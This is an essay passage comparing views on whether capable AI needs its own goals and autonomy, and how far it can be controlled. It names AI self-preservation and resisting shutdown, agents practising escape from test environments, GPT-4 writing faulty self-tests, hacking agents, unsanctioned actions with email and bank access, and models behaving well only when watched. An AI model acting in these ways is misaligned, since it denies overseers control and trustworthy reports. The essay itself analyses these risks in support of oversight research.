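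Minai concludes that people can't have both powerful AGI and complete control of it, even in principle. He proposes aiming for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. He thinks people should expect no more of AGI than they do of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

Part of this conclusion follows from Minai's definition of general intelligence as exploiting the environment on one's own behalf. Under that definition, a system that works only for others can't have general intelligence, however much it can do. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require a system to act on its own behalf. The waiter doesn't seem to need its own final goals either. It has to decide on its own to mop up a spill, but that is a subgoal of looking after the customers. Minai himself says that a person may specify the ultimate goal and leave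 the agent to find subgoals and means.

His conclusion about alignment is easier to accept, since nobody can check in advance what an agent will do in every possible situation. But "almost always" is less reassuring for software than for people. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, 99.9 per cent of them acceptable, makes one unacceptable decision a day. That might be tolerable in a waiter, but a million copies of a software agent would make a million unacceptable decisions a day, and many of them might be the same mistake.

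Minai also criticizes how developers now teach values. They train a model on vast amounts of data and then try to civilize it, which he thinks leaves harmful tendencies hidden in the model. He would rather teach values in stages from the beginning, as children learn to avoid tantrums before they can do much damage. He would also design agents to be more like animals, so people could understand their motives.

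The likeness includes drives such as curiosity and self-preservation, which Minai considers necessary for general intelligence. OpenAI specifically forbids its models to pursue self-preservation, for the good reason that an agent with that goal has a motive to resist being switched off. Adding the drive deliberately would make little sense unless Minai is right that general intelligence needs it. He doesn't promise that agents with such drives would be safe, and concludes that people must accept the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

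### Capable systems without their own goals

Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) rejects Minai's premise. Drexler thinks people expect intelligent machines to have their own goals because every intelligent creature they know evolved. Evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, so an animal's abilities all serve those ends. Training instead favours the model settings that perform best on the training tasks, and the model gains nothing by surviving. It can answer questions well without any lasting aim. Drexler thinks systems at any level of ability could continue to work this way.

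He would organize large projects roughly as governments and companies do. Some AI systems would draw up alternative plans, and others would help people compare them. After people chose a plan, other systems would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and another group would monitor the results. Each system would be more useful if it were more intelligent, but none would need a final goal of its own.

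Drexler accepts that AI can acquire goals in other ways. Language models learn from text by people who want to survive and gain power, and can imitate them. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour. He is more worried about systems that succeed at pleasing people, which could do great harm without having goals of their own. Social media programs, for example, capture attention in ways that cause addiction and polarization.

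Drexler argues that anyone who thinks sufficiently capable AI must become a dangerous autonomous agent has to show this for every design, whereas he needs only one design that avoids it. This is a good answer to Minai if the design works. But companies would also have to use it, even though waiting for people to make decisions takes time.

Suppose a job would take a person ten hours and an agent can work 50 times as fast, finishing in 12 minutes. If the agent stopped five times for a person to spend six minutes choosing among plans, the job would take 42 minutes, and the speedup would fall from 50 times to about 14. A competitor that removed the stops would finish three and a half times as fast. Companies will therefore be tempted to let agents make more decisions, even if nobody wants the agents to have final goals of their own.

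The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more restricted system, a "Scientist AI", that would explain and predict but not act as an agent. People could still use it to choose research problems, by asking which experiment would teach them most and then deciding whether to do it. But it wouldn't replace the agents that companies now use to write code and run experiments, so those companies would have to either give up some of the benefits of automation or keep using agents and accept the risks.

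### Combining intelligence, generality and autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, is less optimistic about steering very capable AI. In *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he treats intelligence, generality and autonomy as separate properties. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining all three, and that people can get much of what they want from systems with only one or two.

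| System | Highly intelligent | General | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Yes | No | No |
| Self-driving car | No | No | Yes |
| Modest personal assistant | No | Yes | Slightly |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre says companies are trying very hard to achieve the combination. This is compatible with Smith's claim because the two mean different things by autonomy. Aguirre means the ability to keep acting without human input or oversight, while Smith means the ability to set one's own ends. A company can work hard on the first while trying to prevent the second.

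Aguirre considers autonomy, in his sense, almost the opposite of control. He imagines working for someone while running a thousand times faster than they do. Even if he wanted to be a good employee, he would wait so long for each answer that he would make most decisions himself. The gap between people and a superintelligence could be even greater, and he compares human control of it to a fern controlling General Motors. People would have to rely on it to want what was good for them, as children rely on their parents. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he includes autonomy in his definition of full AGI, but also says that intelligence is "very multi-dimensional" and that people vary too much for a single human level to exist.

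This danger doesn't depend on AI choosing its own final goals. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, asks what would happen if he gave a language model access to his email and bank account, told it to make him money, and went to sleep. Aguirre replies that the model would almost certainly do things Greenberg didn't approve of. In this example, Greenberg chooses the goal but leaves out nearly everything else he cares about. A ban on self-set final goals would not prevent this, but OpenAI's rules about scope and side effects would help if the model followed them.

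Aguirre would start with a problem and build only as much AI as it requires. A system that manages a calendar, for example, doesn't need expertise in virology. Companies can make more money from systems with all three properties, so he doesn't expect the market to limit AI in this way and wants governments to intervene.

### The risks of open-ended practice

Letting an agent choose what to practise creates risks even if people keep control of its final goals. A rule that favours learning progress applies whatever the agent is learning, so if an agent happened to be improving quickly at breaking out of its test environment, the rule would make it practise that more often. Agents that write their own tests may also write faulty ones, as GPT-4 did for slicing a potato.

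Agreeing on a scope is also harder for an open-ended agent, because its purpose is to find subgoals that nobody has thought of. People can limit its tools, time and spending instead, and OpenAI suggests recording such limits in a standard form that software can check and enforce. These limits are easy to maintain for a simulated robot arm but less reliable for agents that are good at hacking, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

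Researchers can therefore study open-ended learning most safely with weak agents in small simulated worlds. Most of the experiments described earlier did this, but such experiments are the least informative about superintelligence. A laboratory that repeated them with its most capable models would learn more, but would need much stronger safeguards.

### An oversight or a choice?

The lack of work on AI that chooses its own final goals is mostly deliberate. OpenAI has published both its prohibition and its reasons. Smith adds a commercial reason, since an AI with its own purposes could refuse to work, or people could come to owe it something. He observes that those most worried about catastrophe and those most worried about profits want the same kind of system. Developers have good reasons to avoid this work, so low spending on it isn't neglect.

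Nobody has given a comparable reason to avoid altogether building AI that chooses its own exploratory goals and research problems. The risks are reasons to limit what the agents can access. A laboratory that wants unexpected discoveries has good reason to let agents explore, if people can check the results and stop the agents. It is less clear whether the field needs more laboratories doing this, because nobody knows how much of it the large developers already do.

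If Smith or Minai is right, developers who avoid building AI that chooses its own final goals may still end up with systems that form their own goals, without having studied how such systems behave. Research on whether systems keep their assigned goals would help, and it doesn't require building an AI that is free to choose its own.

For example, researchers could assign the same goal to a series of increasingly capable models, ask each one to criticize the goal, and then place it in a simulated job where it could act on its criticisms. If the better critics abandoned the goal no more often than the worse ones, Smith's worry would look less serious. The models would have to be unable to recognize the test, or they might behave well only because they knew people were watching. Even then, a good result wouldn't fully answer Smith, who points out that a system with a suppressed will and a system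 with no will might look identical.
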